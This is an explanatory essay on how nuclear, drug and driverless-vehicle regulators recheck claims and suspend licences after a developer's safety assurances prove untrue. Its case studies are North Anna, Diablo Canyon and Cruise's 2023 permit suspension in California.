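# How licensing authorities respond when a developer's safety assurances prove untrue

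## Why a safety licence rests on the developer's word

A safety licence is permission from a public body, the licensing authority, to start or continue an activity that could seriously hurt people. Nuclear reactors need one. New medicines and, in some places, driverless cars do too, though it may be called an approval or a permit. The company asking for a licence is the applicant, and it becomes the licensee once it has one. In Britain, the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to install or operate certain kinds of nuclear plant without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which can attach safety conditions to it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs.

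These authorities decide mostly on evidence that the applicant itself has produced. Drug approval is the clearest example. A company that wants to sell a drug must first test it and then send the results to FDA's drug centre, where physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists review them. The centre generally expects two well-designed clinical trials, so that approval doesn't depend on one lucky result. But it "doesn't actually test drugs itself", according to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*.

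A safety assurance is a developer's statement to an authority or the public that its product, plant or process is safe or meets a stated requirement. A licence depends on many such assurances. If one proves untrue, the authority has to work out how much it still knows about the product, plant or process.

### What goes into an application

A reactor application starts from design criteria, the authority's general requirements for what the plant must do and withstand. The American set of 55 goes back to a draft of July 1967 and took effect in February 1971. The applicant designs a plant to meet the criteria and analyses it to show that it does, for instance by calculating how pipes and their supports would move in an earthquake. It gathers the results in a safety analysis report, which the authority's staff review against the regulations, as NRC's *Safety Review* describes.

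British regulators ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022), ONR's guide for its own inspectors, divides a submission into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim might be that a pump will start when operators need it. The evidence would be the pump's test records, and the argument would explain why those tests are enough to support the claim. Dallas warns inspectors about documents with a lot of evidence and little argument, and about the reverse.

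ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, says that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, because somebody has to carry out what it requires. The draft also says that a safety case in the early design stages is more a statement of intentions than a proof. ONR expected to publish the final version of the principles in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

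Quality assurance is the set of documented controls meant to ensure that a design and its construction match what the company promised. These controls govern such things as who reviews a calculation and how design information passes from one firm to another. They are needed because the analyses and the safety case cannot show that workers built what the designers drew, or that the designers used the right version of the data. Altman, Ankrum and Brach's *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, a 1984 report by NRC staff to Congress, describes how the requirement arose. In 1968 a licensing board hearing the case of the Zion plant ruled that it would go no further until the licensee presented a quality assurance programme and the government had criteria for judging it. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, then wrote 18 criteria, drawing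 on military, space and reactor experience, and brought them into force in June 1970.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* requires applicants to describe their quality assurance programme in the safety analysis report. The application therefore contains assurances about both the plant and how the company checks its own work. If an assurance about a check is untrue, it casts doubt on everything the company approved using that check.

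### What the authority checks, and why it stops there

Dallas tells inspectors that it is "seldom possible or necessary to assess a submission in its entirety", so they work by sampling. Before reading much of the submission, an inspector should decide what a good one ought to contain, because a reader who starts with the applicant's text can easily miss what it leaves out, and omissions are often the most serious faults. The inspector then looks broadly at the main claims and examines most closely those where the stakes, novelty or uncertainty are high. One technique, the "deep thin slice", is to follow a narrow topic through several layers of references to the underlying data. On site, three or four samples are usually enough, and the inspector should normally choose them. An inspector short of time should take fewer samples but examine each as thoroughly as before.

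Regulators sample partly because they have too few staff to check everything. The 1984 NRC report warned Congress that several of the improvements it recommended could each use up the whole budget and workforce set aside for developing the agency's quality assurance programme. Regulators also have less expertise in the design than the applicant's engineers, who have usually worked on it for years. Dallas suggests asking those engineers to present their case in person as a quick way for an inspector to understand it. ONR can hire outside specialists, but they may only advise. Access is also limited, because the original data are in the files of the company and its contractors, and steel already encased in concrete is hard to inspect again.

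Authorities also rely on the developer as a matter of principle. Under ONR's draft principles, the licensee has prime responsibility for nuclear safety and cannot delegate it. American law is much the same. Altman and colleagues explain that the owner is responsible for the quality of the plant, while the NRC is responsible for public health and safety and can refuse an operating licence if the owner has failed. If an authority redid every calculation, it would in effect become a second designer, and somebody else would have to check its work.

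In 1978 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported in *Quality Assurance in the Construction of Nuclear Powerplants* that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors did little independent testing of construction work. The inspectors relied heavily on the utilities' self-evaluations and spent much of their time on site reading documents. Six years later, Altman and colleagues were still criticising the NRC for focusing on form and paperwork at the expense of the finished work, and they called for more resident inspectors and team inspections.

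Sometimes an inspector has only a company representative's word in a meeting, with no document to support it. Dallas allows the inspector to accept such an assurance if it meets at least one of several conditions. For example, the case would stand without it, it is purely factual, or the speaker is competent, informed and entitled to make it. Meeting one condition would be a low bar on its own, but the guide separately requires further evidence for anything central to the case, even if the company has to repeat the work behind the original assertion. The guide also says the written record should name the person who gave the assurance, partly to remind them that they are formally responsible.

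### What an oath adds

American reactor law applies the same idea on a larger scale. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Filing of application; oath or affirmation* requires the applicant or an authorised officer to sign every application for a reactor licence, and every amendment, under oath or affirmation. Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules, keeps the requirement. The authorities can prosecute a signer who knowingly makes a false statement. Instead of swearing before a notary, the signer can include a prescribed sentence declaring "under penalty of perjury" that the contents are true and correct.

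NRC's *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation* (2001) describes the oath's main purpose as making the signer more aware of the legal duty to tell the truth. A separate American criminal statute already covers knowingly false statements to federal agencies, sworn or not, so the oath probably does more to make the signer take that duty seriously than to extend the law. It puts a particular person's name to the application and makes it harder for that person to claim later that the statement was a formality.

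The oath does not make the statement accurate. In 2001 the signer was typically a site vice president, and the NRC accepts any representative whom senior management has authorised in writing. The signer will rarely have done the calculations, and can honestly swear only to a belief that colleagues and contractors did them properly. That belief can be sincere and wrong. The NRC's secretary, Chilk (1987), in *Staff Requirements*, circulated the text of a new rule which recognised that false statements to the agency could be inadvertent as well as intentional. The duty to be accurate is therefore separate from the oath. The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* requires the information that applicants and licensees give the agency to be complete and accurate in all material respects. This covers the many documents that nobody swears to, such as most requests for exemptions.

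### Two kinds of damage

Suppose a bridge builder assures the authority that its engineers have calculated the load on each of the bridge's 400 joints. After the bridge opens, an inspector picks a joint at random, asks for the calculation and learns that nobody did it.

The first kind of damage is that the authority no longer knows whether that joint will hold, as it once thought it did. The joint may still be strong, since builders often use more steel than they need. The NRC reasoned this way when it suspended the licence of the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Its *Order Suspending License* (1981) called it "uncertain" how far important structures would withstand an earthquake, but did not find that they would fail.

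The second kind concerns the other 399 joints, for which the authority has only the same builder's word. Suppose, as an invented example, that 19 builders in 20 are careful and skip one calculation in 100, while the twentieth is careless and skips one in ten. Discovering one missing calculation raises the chance that this builder is careless from 5% to about 34%, and the number of missing calculations the authority should expect among the remaining joints rises from about 6 to about 16. An earlier inspection that found nothing wrong would only partly reassure the authority, because a random check of 20 joints would miss every gap left by the careless builder about one time in eight. Real inspectors choose their samples more carefully, but the reasoning requires only that some companies are more careful, or more honest, than others.

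The authorities' experience supports this. After a bribery scandal among makers of generic drugs, FDA reported that every applicant caught making illegal payments to FDA employees had also made fraudulent submissions. *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (FDA, 1991) says that in most instances where the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, it later found them in others. These firms were already under suspicion and FDA gave no figures, so the findings don't establish a general rate. Dallas offers inspectors a similar rule of thumb for honest companies, that a weakness, once found, is "most unlikely to be an isolated case". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that this is because any error an NRC inspector finds at a plant has already got past the company's own procedures, supervisors,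 tests and audits, and so reveals a weakness in each of them.

The extent of the second kind of damage depends on the source of the falsehood. FDA accepted that if one individual was wholly responsible and could have affected only a few applications, it could check only those. If the fault lies in a reviewing procedure that the whole company used, the checks can't be limited in this way. FDA also pointed out that sloppiness, as well as deliberate falsehood, makes data unreliable, and that a pattern of innocent errors can throw doubt on the rest of a firm's data.

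### Four responses, and how they differ from punishment

An authority in this position can stop the activity by suspending the company's licence or, if the company does not have one yet, by halting the review of its application. Closing the bridge keeps people off it while nobody knows whether the joint will hold, but it does not help anyone find out.

When a safety calculation is missing, engineers have to do it and redo enough of the others to show whether the omission was isolated. It helps if these engineers do not work for the developer. The NRC required a programme of this kind before Diablo Canyon could load fuel.

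A correct calculation is of little use if the joint on the bridge differs from the one in the drawings. So the authority may also measure the steel on site and compare the builder's summaries with the original test results. The data fraud at Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant called for this kind of inspection. Dallas advises inspectors always to remember that a plant may not match its paperwork.

The last response is to audit the developer's earlier statements, including those nobody has yet questioned. The builder may have given the same assurance about three other bridges. The audit mainly addresses the second kind of damage, by helping the authority find out which of the company's statements it can still rely on.

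Redoing, inspecting and auditing are all forms of re-verification, which means checking again, from the original evidence, a claim the authority had already accepted. Punishments such as fines and prosecutions settle who was to blame and may deter other companies, but even a large fine does not supply the calculation missing for the builder's joint.

In 1991, FDA argued that checking a firm's data before continuing the scientific review was not a sanction, so it needed neither a prior hearing nor proof of intent. It also saw no reason to wait for a criminal case to reach a particular stage. One commenter objected that delaying review of everything a suspected firm had pending amounted to banning the firm, which FDA then had no power to do. FDA replied that a delay might affect the timing of an approval but did not rule one out. The objection has some force, since a company loses money while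 its drug waits for review, whatever the agency calls the delay. In practice, though, a recheck should end once the evidence has been gathered, unlike a penalty, which continues regardless of what anyone learns about the product.

The two can also conflict. Another commenter told FDA that a firm that discovered fraud in its own files, and thought the agency unlikely to find it, would have no incentive to come forward. FDA agreed that the problem was important but left it to its policy on penalties. The NRC had a similar concern four years earlier. The rule text that Chilk circulated reserved the label "material false statement" for the worst cases, partly because people afraid of the label might withhold information.

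## When a safety assurance counts as false

The phrase "material false statement" comes from section 186a of the Atomic Energy Act, the statute that governs American reactor licensing. Under it the NRC may revoke a licence for "any material false statement in the application", or in any further statement of fact that the agency demands under section 182. The phrase leaves open whether a company can make a false statement by staying silent, how much a fact has to matter, and whether the company must have known that what it said was untrue. The NRC had to answer these questions in the 1970s, in a case about a geological fault.

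### The fault at North Anna

Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) planned four reactors at North Anna, Virginia. In 1970 a local geology professor told the company's resident engineer that serious faulting was evident at the site. The engineer did not see why this mattered and did not tell his superiors, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975). VEPCO also withheld a geologist's report from the regulators. On 30 April 1973, about a week after beginning its own study of the fault, the company filed the final safety analysis report for the first two reactors, which stated that "faulting of rock at this site is neither known nor is it suspected".

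That August a citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, asked the Atomic Energy Commission to reopen the licensing proceedings. VEPCO, independent geologists and government officials then investigated and confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors. In June 1974 the commission decided that the fault was inactive and posed no danger, and let construction continue. A federal court agreed. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's (1976) summary of the evidence, the decomposed rock above the bedrock had not discernibly moved in 500,000 years.

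This left the question of whether VEPCO had made false statements about a fault that turned out to be harmless. The Coalition alleged 24 false statements, and the parties agreed to try 19. In 1975 a three-member licensing board, a panel that hears disputes within the NRC, found 12 and fined VEPCO the maximum of $5,000 for each. The following year the Commission, made up of the commissioners who head the NRC, cut the number to seven and the total to $32,500. Both sides appealed. The Fourth Circuit upheld the Commission on every point in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

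The Commission held that a company can make a material false statement by leaving something out, at least on issues of major importance to a licensing decision. It reasoned that it could not do its job without full information. VEPCO's omissions included failing twice to present evidence of suspected faulting at its construction permit hearings, and failing to hand over its geology consultant's reports.

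The Commission held that a fact is material if "a reasonable staff member should consider the information in question in doing his job". The licensing board had already rejected a stricter test, under which a statement would be material only if an official had relied on it or would have acted differently had it been true. Materiality also depends on timing. When a hearing is under way and a decision is close, the company must promptly supply even arguably relevant data. The geological fault was material, although harmless, because a reviewer judging whether the ground was stable would have wanted to know about it.

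The parties agreed that VEPCO had believed its statements when it made them. The Commission held that this was no defence, because a company can be liable under section 186 without knowing that a statement is false. The licensing board had also treated the company as knowing whatever its engineer knew. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility whenever staff at the construction site failed to pass on bad news.

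The Commission cleared VEPCO on two charges about a consultant's opinion. The Fourth Circuit noted that the consultant sincerely held the opinion and had based it on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent. It found nothing in the decision that would protect an opinion nobody genuinely held, or a false statement disguised as an opinion. Whether an expert has given a false opinion therefore depends partly on whether the expert believed it.

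### Complete and accurate information

For the next decade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used the label "material false statement" for innocent mistakes and deliberate deception alike. Its 1987 rule separated the general duty to be accurate from that label. Paragraph (a) of the rule, *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), sets out the duty, which also covers the records a company must keep. The NRC can impose any of its sanctions for a breach, including revocation, without proving intent. It said it would rarely use the old label. For a written or sworn statement, the examples in the text that Chilk circulated required the company to have known that the statement was wrong or incomplete, or to have shown careless disregard for whether it was. One commissioner proposed explaining careless disregard as recklessness or "callous indifference", which is worse than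 ordinary negligence.

Paragraph (b) covers failures to report and is more lenient than the North Anna ruling. A company must notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security. It breaches this paragraph only if it recognised the significance and still failed to report. VEPCO's engineer did not recognise it, so the company's silence in 1970 might not have breached paragraph (b). The claim in 1973 that nobody knew of or suspected any faulting would still have breached paragraph (a). The NRC defended the narrower duty by arguing that companies can more easily report what they themselves recognise as significant than predict what the agency will think material. By then the NRC also had several specific reporting rules that had not existed at the time of the North Anna decision.

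The rule applies only to licensees and applicants, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* (2015) acknowledged in response to a petition from James Lieberman. Lieberman wanted it to cover everyone who seeks the agency's approval, including those who submit "topical reports", industry documents on a single safety subject that the NRC can use in licensing several plants. The agency thought his points had merit but later dropped the idea. Lieberman told RadWaste Monitor that people who submit such reports are now responsible only for deliberate errors, so a careless mistake could enter several applications without its author breaking the rule.

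FDA's definitions are broader. *AIP Procedures*, FDA's staff instructions on applications with doubtful data, defines an "untrue statement of material fact" as a false statement, a misstatement or an omission of a fact. The FDA centre handling the application decides whether the untruth is material, and should do so in writing. A "wrongful act" is anything that may subvert the integrity of the review, including bribery, fraud or a pattern of careless errors. A pattern means more than one instance involving subject matter important to the evaluation, so two careless errors on such matters could be enough. The definition is mainly about whether reviewers can trust the data, even though the word "wrongful" suggests blame.

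### The audit that nobody mentioned

At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, the NRC had to decide how serious it was to omit information that proved unimportant. This case was separate from the earthquake calculations that led the agency to suspend the plant's licence in 1981. In July 1977 the owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), asked its main piping contractor, Pullman, to obtain an independent audit of Pullman's work. The auditors, Nuclear Services Corporation, reported on 24 October that they had found little evidence to verify that work done before early 1974 was adequate, and that Pullman's controls still did not meet the federal quality assurance criteria.

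A licensing board had held a hearing on quality assurance at the plant less than a week earlier, and a PG&E manager had testified that the company's programme was generally effective. PG&E received the audit in February 1978, along with a draft in which Pullman disputed it. In March PG&E again told the board that its programme was acceptable, without mentioning the audit. PG&E then checked Pullman's work itself between April and June and concluded that the audit was largely wrong, though it found some smaller deficiencies to correct.

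The audit became an issue in October 1983, when local opponents of the plant asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revoke the licence or keep it suspended. Richard DeYoung, the NRC's director of inspection and enforcement, ruled on the request in the NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1984). He called the question "a close call", but found that PG&E had made a material false statement by omission. He reasoned that the company should have disclosed the audit when it arrived, before knowing whether it was right, because the audit appeared to contradict testimony that the board was still considering. He also treated PG&E as knowing what its contractor had known since October 1977.

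He then placed the violation at Severity Level IV, the lowest on the NRC's scale for false statements, and proposed a notice of violation with no fine. He saw no sign of deliberate concealment, and both PG&E and the NRC's staff had eventually agreed that the audit revealed no significant breakdown.

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (1984), the Commission accepted the notice of violation but raised the severity from Level IV to Level III, with one commissioner disapproving. Level IV was for an "inadvertent clerical or similar error", and the Commission did not think PG&E's silence about the audit looked inadvertent. It also said that even though the audit later proved insignificant, the board had lacked relevant information while it was forming a decision. The Commission accepted that the violation might be less serious because the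 board did not rule until 1981, long after PG&E had discounted the audit. The NRC issued the notice in September 1984.

The Commission had the better argument. Level IV covered only information that would probably not have led the NRC to ask further questions, and DeYoung himself thought his staff would probably have asked some. More generally, if a reassuring result made an omission trivial, companies could hold back bad news while they checked it and disclose only what the checks confirmed. The Environmental Law Reporter had similarly criticized the North Anna licensing board, which declined to suspend VEPCO's permits partly because the fault was inactive. The Reporter argued that the purpose of reporting was to let the regulator make its own assessment early.

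### Errors, selections, forecasts and promises

Suppose an engineer enters the wrong weight for a pipe, the calculation makes the pipe look safer than it is, and a vice president swears to the application in good faith. The statement is false even though the vice president has not committed perjury, and it is material if the calculation bears on whether the pipe would survive an earthquake. Under the 1976 ruling, it would have been called a material false statement. Since 1987, it has been a breach of paragraph (a) but has not carried that label. If the company finds and corrects the mistake promptly, before the NRC relies on it or asks about it, the NRC will generally take no enforcement action.

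Regulators can also be wrong when they allege that a statement was false. Zech (1986), a letter to Congress from the NRC's chairman, lists the agency's enforcement actions for material false statements. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, the NRC proposed a $125,000 penalty because the operating limits the company had submitted allegedly didn't match the plant as designed and built. In 1986 the agency withdrew four of the alleged violations. Because of its errors in those four, it also withdrew the penalty for the remaining violation.

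A company can mislead with a true figure by leaving out other results. If a manufacturer tests 12 valves, two leak, and it reports only that ten held at full pressure, its report is accurate but incomplete. The NRC's rule, the North Anna ruling and FDA's definition can all cover such an omission, so the dispute would be over whether it was material. The manufacturer might say that a faulty test rig caused both leaks, but a reasonable reviewer would want to judge that explanation, which is a good reason to report the leaks along with it. However, the NRC accepted in 1987 that a reviewer's request for clarification does not by itself show that the original information was incomplete.

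Forecasts are harder to call false. If engineers predict that a pipe will last 40 years and it cracks after 12, the reasoning about VEPCO's consultant suggests that the forecast was not a false statement, provided they believed it and based it on careful work. But a statement about the facts behind the forecast can still be false, for example if the engineers said they had tested 30 samples when they had tested three. The NRC can also act on the crack without finding that anyone's statement was false, because section 186a allows it to revoke a licence over newly revealed conditions that would have justified refusing the original licence.

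The NRC has treated at least one broken promise as a false statement. Zech reports that the owner of the Nine Mile Point plant in New York told the agency it would complete certain modifications by a specific date, but did not install the equipment in time. The NRC included $5,000 for this in a $225,000 penalty, which the company paid in 1981. This stretches the meaning of "false", since a company that sincerely intends to meet a deadline is telling the truth about its plans. It would be easier to defend a penalty for failing to tell the agency once the company realises it will miss the date. A claim that work is already finished is simpler to judge. The owner of the Brunswick plant in North Carolina said it had corrected a list of safety equipment, but the list still contained errors six months later, and the NRC issued a notice of violation.

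### Whether intent should matter

The main argument for ignoring intent is that the public faces the same danger whether a company lied or made a mistake. A regulator that has to prove what managers knew will also act later, and sometimes not at all. The North Anna licensing board conceded that penalties cannot deter a wholly innocent act, but thought that penalizing unintentional false statements could make companies work harder to gather accurate information. Without such penalties, a company might be better off if its managers never heard from its engineers on site.

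On the other side, the NRC was concerned that charging companies with a material false statement would make them less candid, because most people, according to Chilk's text, equate that charge with lying. A few commenters disagreed, arguing that a frightening label would make companies report sooner and more fully. The NRC offered no figures to settle this. Strict liability can also be unfair if the rules are unclear. Lester Kornblith, a member of the North Anna board who dissented in part, would have excused several of VEPCO's statements because the reporting requirements had changed between 1968 and 1973. He would still have fined the company $75,000 for one continuing violation alone.

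A good-faith defence protects honest mistakes, but it would have decided the North Anna case in VEPCO's favour, since everyone accepted that the company had believed what it said. A Justice Department memorandum from May 1977, published by the American watchdog group POGO, shows that the department had opened a criminal investigation into the company. The memorandum's title, which the Fourth Circuit quoted, begins "Recommending Against Prosecution". California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, has a narrower defence. It excuses a false statement only if the statement was reasonable as well as made in good faith.

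The NRC's approach since 1987 seems better than either extreme. The duty to be accurate is strict, but prompt correction usually avoids a penalty, and the agency reserves its harshest label for people who knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was. A company that reports its own error may still have to pay for a long recheck, so it still has some reason to stay silent.

### What a recheck requires

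To justify re-verification, an authority needs to know only that an assurance was untrue and that it mattered. At North Anna, investigators established in 1973 that the fault existed, and the government ruled on its safety in June 1974, but the Commission did not settle VEPCO's liability until 1976. At Diablo Canyon, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff examined Pullman's records and interviewed its workers before DeYoung ruled on PG&E's failure to disclose the audit. An outside contractor had also reviewed about 100 X-ray images of welds and taken its own weld measurements by then. None of these checks required knowing why PG&E had not disclosed the audit.

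Punishment usually requires more than a false statement, and intent tends to matter more as the punishment becomes more severe. VEPCO's fine shows that a civil penalty need not depend on knowledge, but a prison sentence does. The federal crime of knowingly making false statements carries a maximum of five years in prison, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Senior Resident Inspector Found Guilty of Making False Statements*. The NRC told plants about one such prosecution in *NRC Information Notice No. 87-64* (1987), after a court convicted two former security contractors at the Limerick plant over falsified training records. The NRC can also act directly against individuals who cause a violation, but only for deliberate misconduct (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1992).

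Section 186a allows the NRC to revoke a licence even for an innocent falsehood, so revocation is a less obvious example. But only one of the 25 cases on Zech's list had ended in revocation, that of American Testing Laboratories, whose manager had wilfully lied to an inspector.

An authority can begin a recheck before it establishes that anything is false. Section 182 allows the NRC to demand further sworn statements at any time while a licence is in force, to help it decide whether to modify or revoke it. The FDA can likewise inspect a firm when it only suspects a wrongful act.

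## Stopping the licensed activity while claims are rechecked

A recheck can take years, so the authority has to decide early whether the activity may continue in the meantime. The five main ways to stop it differ in how much the authority must show first, and in who has to prove what before the activity can start again.

### Five ways to stop

An immediate suspension takes effect as soon as the authority issues it, and any hearing comes afterwards. When the NRC suspended PG&E's licence for Diablo Canyon in November 1981, it gave the company 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing. In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended a driverless testing permit held by Cruise, a General Motors company (California DMV, 2023). It gave Cruise 60 days to request a hearing and warned that a request would not lift the suspension. Neither authority had to prove that the product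 was dangerous, but each needed a reason not to wait. The federal Administrative Procedure Act, which binds the NRC, normally entitles a licensee to written notice and a chance to correct the problem before a suspension. It makes exceptions for wilful conduct and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

When a suspension can only follow a hearing, the licensee keeps operating while the authority makes its case. In formal federal hearings, the burden of proof normally falls on whoever proposes the order, here the authority. Agencies often begin with an order to show cause, which tells the company to explain why it should not be penalised. The order makes the company answer first, but does not by itself determine who bears the burden of proof.

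A voluntary standstill is a company's own decision to stop the licensed activity. It starts quickly because nobody has to prove anything first. The company can usually end it just as easily, unless it has promised to wait for the authority's agreement.

An authority can also freeze an application, as Japan's nuclear regulator did with its review of the Hamaoka plant and as FDA does when it defers review of a suspect firm's drugs. This needs the least justification, because the applicant has no permission to lose and already had to show that its product meets the requirements.

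To revoke a licence, the authority has to establish the grounds. Revocation ends the licence, so a company that wants to return must apply again. It is poorly suited to a recheck because it takes away the licence before anyone has found out whether the product is safe.

Once an authority has justified a suspension, the licensee must justify restarting, so in practice it is in the same position as an applicant. Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies behind its suspension, and PG&E could not load fuel until the NRC was satisfied with the results of its recheck.

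### The case for suspending Diablo Canyon's licence

The NRC licensed PG&E on 22 September 1981 to load fuel into Diablo Canyon's first reactor and test it at up to 5% of full power. Six days later the company reported that engineers analysing how equipment in the first reactor building would behave in an earthquake had used a drawing of the second. The plant's second reactor is a mirror image of the first, the NRC's chairman told Congress in *Diablo Canyon Licensing Concerns* (Palladino, 1983).

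PG&E promised not to load fuel until it had resolved the problem. It began redoing parts of the earthquake analysis and found more errors. NRC inspectors then visited PG&E and its earthquake consultant, URS/John A. Blume and Associates, and concluded that PG&E had not properly controlled how design information passed between the two firms or was distributed among PG&E's own design groups.

On 19 November the Commission suspended the licence until PG&E completed an independent design verification programme. It reasoned that, contrary to statements in PG&E's application, parts of the plant important to safety might not be properly designed to withstand earthquakes. PG&E also appeared to have broken the federal quality assurance rules. If the Commission had known this by 22 September, it would not have issued the licence "until the questions raised had been resolved".

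The argument relies mainly on the Commission's claim that it would not have issued the licence in September if it had known about the errors. The Commission did not have to show that any pipe would break, only that suspension would put PG&E back where it would have been if everyone had known the facts in time. This seems fair, since a company should not gain from finding its errors six days after getting a licence rather than six days before. The claim also supports a suspension better than a revocation, because the Commission said it would have delayed the licence, not refused it.

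However, this reasoning doesn't explain why the suspension had to come before a hearing. To justify that timing, the Commission relied on the seriousness of the violations and on its uncertainty about whether equipment needed for safe fuel loading and low-power testing would survive an earthquake. One of the five commissioners, Thomas Roberts, thought this was not enough.

### Roberts's dissent

Roberts supported the verification programme and accepted that the Commission could suspend a licence over false statements in an application. He objected to using emergency powers when there was so little danger. The reactor contained no fuel. PG&E had promised in writing not to load any until the NRC's staff agreed, and two NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant. Even after loading fuel, PG&E would have had to keep the reactor in cold shutdown, because its existing operating rules required working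 cooling fans before the reactor could go further, and the drawing error had cast doubt on the fans' supports.

Roberts cited earlier decisions in which the Commission had said that emergency action should match the risk, and that breaking a regulation does not automatically require suspension. He said the Commission could have taken a milder step by continuing to rely on PG&E's promise, writing a ban on fuel loading into the licence, or offering the company a hearing and a chance to correct the problem first. He thought licensees could be trusted to keep such promises, partly because the NRC could act at once against any that broke them. As recently as 10 November, the Commission had itself relied on PG&E's promise in court when opposing an injunction against the licence.

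Roberts was right about the danger, because the Commission was worried about activities that PG&E was not carrying out and had agreed not to begin. PG&E's earlier statements had just proved unreliable, but this promise was easier to check. An inspector at the plant can see whether workers are loading fuel, but not whether engineers used the right drawing in a calculation years ago.

Roberts was less convincing about who should control the restart. PG&E had promised to wait only until the staff agreed, whereas the Commission's order stated publicly what the company had to submit and left the decision to the NRC. The order also let California's governor and the plant's opponents comment on who would do the recheck and how. Roberts opposed this too, because he thought the Commission should judge such matters independently. The best choice would probably have been to write a ban into the licence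 with the same restart conditions, because that would have bound PG&E without requiring the Commission to find an emergency.

The recheck then grew far beyond the original drawing. By March 1983, Palladino told Congress, PG&E had committed to verifying the earthquake design of every safety-related structure, system and component. The NRC also planned to restore permission in steps, deciding separately on fuel loading, low-power testing and full power. The schedule attached to Palladino's testimony put the full-power decision in June 1983, but the NRC did not conclude that process until August 1984, with its *Memorandum and Order* (1984). PG&E might have kept its promise throughout, but that promise was not designed for a recheck lasting nearly three years.

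### The Cruise collision and what officials saw

Cruise developed the artificial intelligence that drove its cars, and the company carried paying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. It needed permits from the DMV and separate authorization from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved an expansion of the driverless service on 10 August 2023.

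At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

The engineering firm Exponent later investigated the collision for Cruise. According to Cruise's summary, the car had tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly before the collision, but then misclassified its impact with her as a side collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

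In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and General Motors had hired to examine Cruise's dealings with officials. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and they did not mention the dragging unless asked.

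In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise's staff said they had played the full version. Quinn Emanuel thought the staff had played it or tried to, but a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV saw. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any of the officials, so its account relies mainly on Cruise's employees and records.

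At a meeting that afternoon with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies, the video did play properly, and a fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Cruise's staff said it had, and replayed the video as many as six times. Two of the four Cruise employees there had never seen the full video, and one compared noticing the second movement to a "jolt of lightning". The full video could therefore have informed the DMV of the dragging, but only if it played properly and people watched to the end. Saying aloud that the car had dragged the woman would have been much more reliable.

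The CPUC heard about the collision by telephone. CPUC analyst Ashlyn Kong stated in a sworn declaration filed with the CPUC (2023) that Cruise's representative neither mentioned the dragging nor offered to share any video. The representative agreed that he did not mention the dragging but remembered offering the video, and an internal message from 24 October gives his account some support. A second analyst, Dilgassa (2023), declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise supplied the full video on 19 October in response to a formal request.

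Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, are harder to excuse. NHTSA asked on its form for a description of events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, records that Cruise left out the dragging from its reports of 3 and 11 October and first included it on 3 November. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video before filing the first report, which is evidence that it was not trying to hide the dragging from the agency altogether. But a bad connection cannot explain an omission from a written report, and Cruise could have corrected the omission in its second report eight days later.

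### The suspension and the penalties

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. By 23 October, Cruise had heard from a political consultant that a suspension was likely. The next morning, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the DMV's director to ask for another solution, and colleagues asked for one more day of talks, but the suspension order arrived at 10:28 a.m.

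The California DMV suspended two Cruise permits, one for driverless testing and one for deployment, which covered the public service. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds. Under the deployment rules, the department found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under the testing rules, it found that an act or omission by Cruise had made its testing an unreasonable risk, and that public safety required an immediate stop. The testing order treated Cruise's silence as a danger in itself, because it made it harder for the department to judge in time whether the cars were safe.

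The DMV set no end date. It gave Cruise a list of questions to answer before it would consider reinstatement, including what caused the second movement, how Cruise had tested its changes and why it had not shared complete footage at the start. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board, but it could not carry passengers in driverless cars because its authority from the CPUC depended on the DMV permit.

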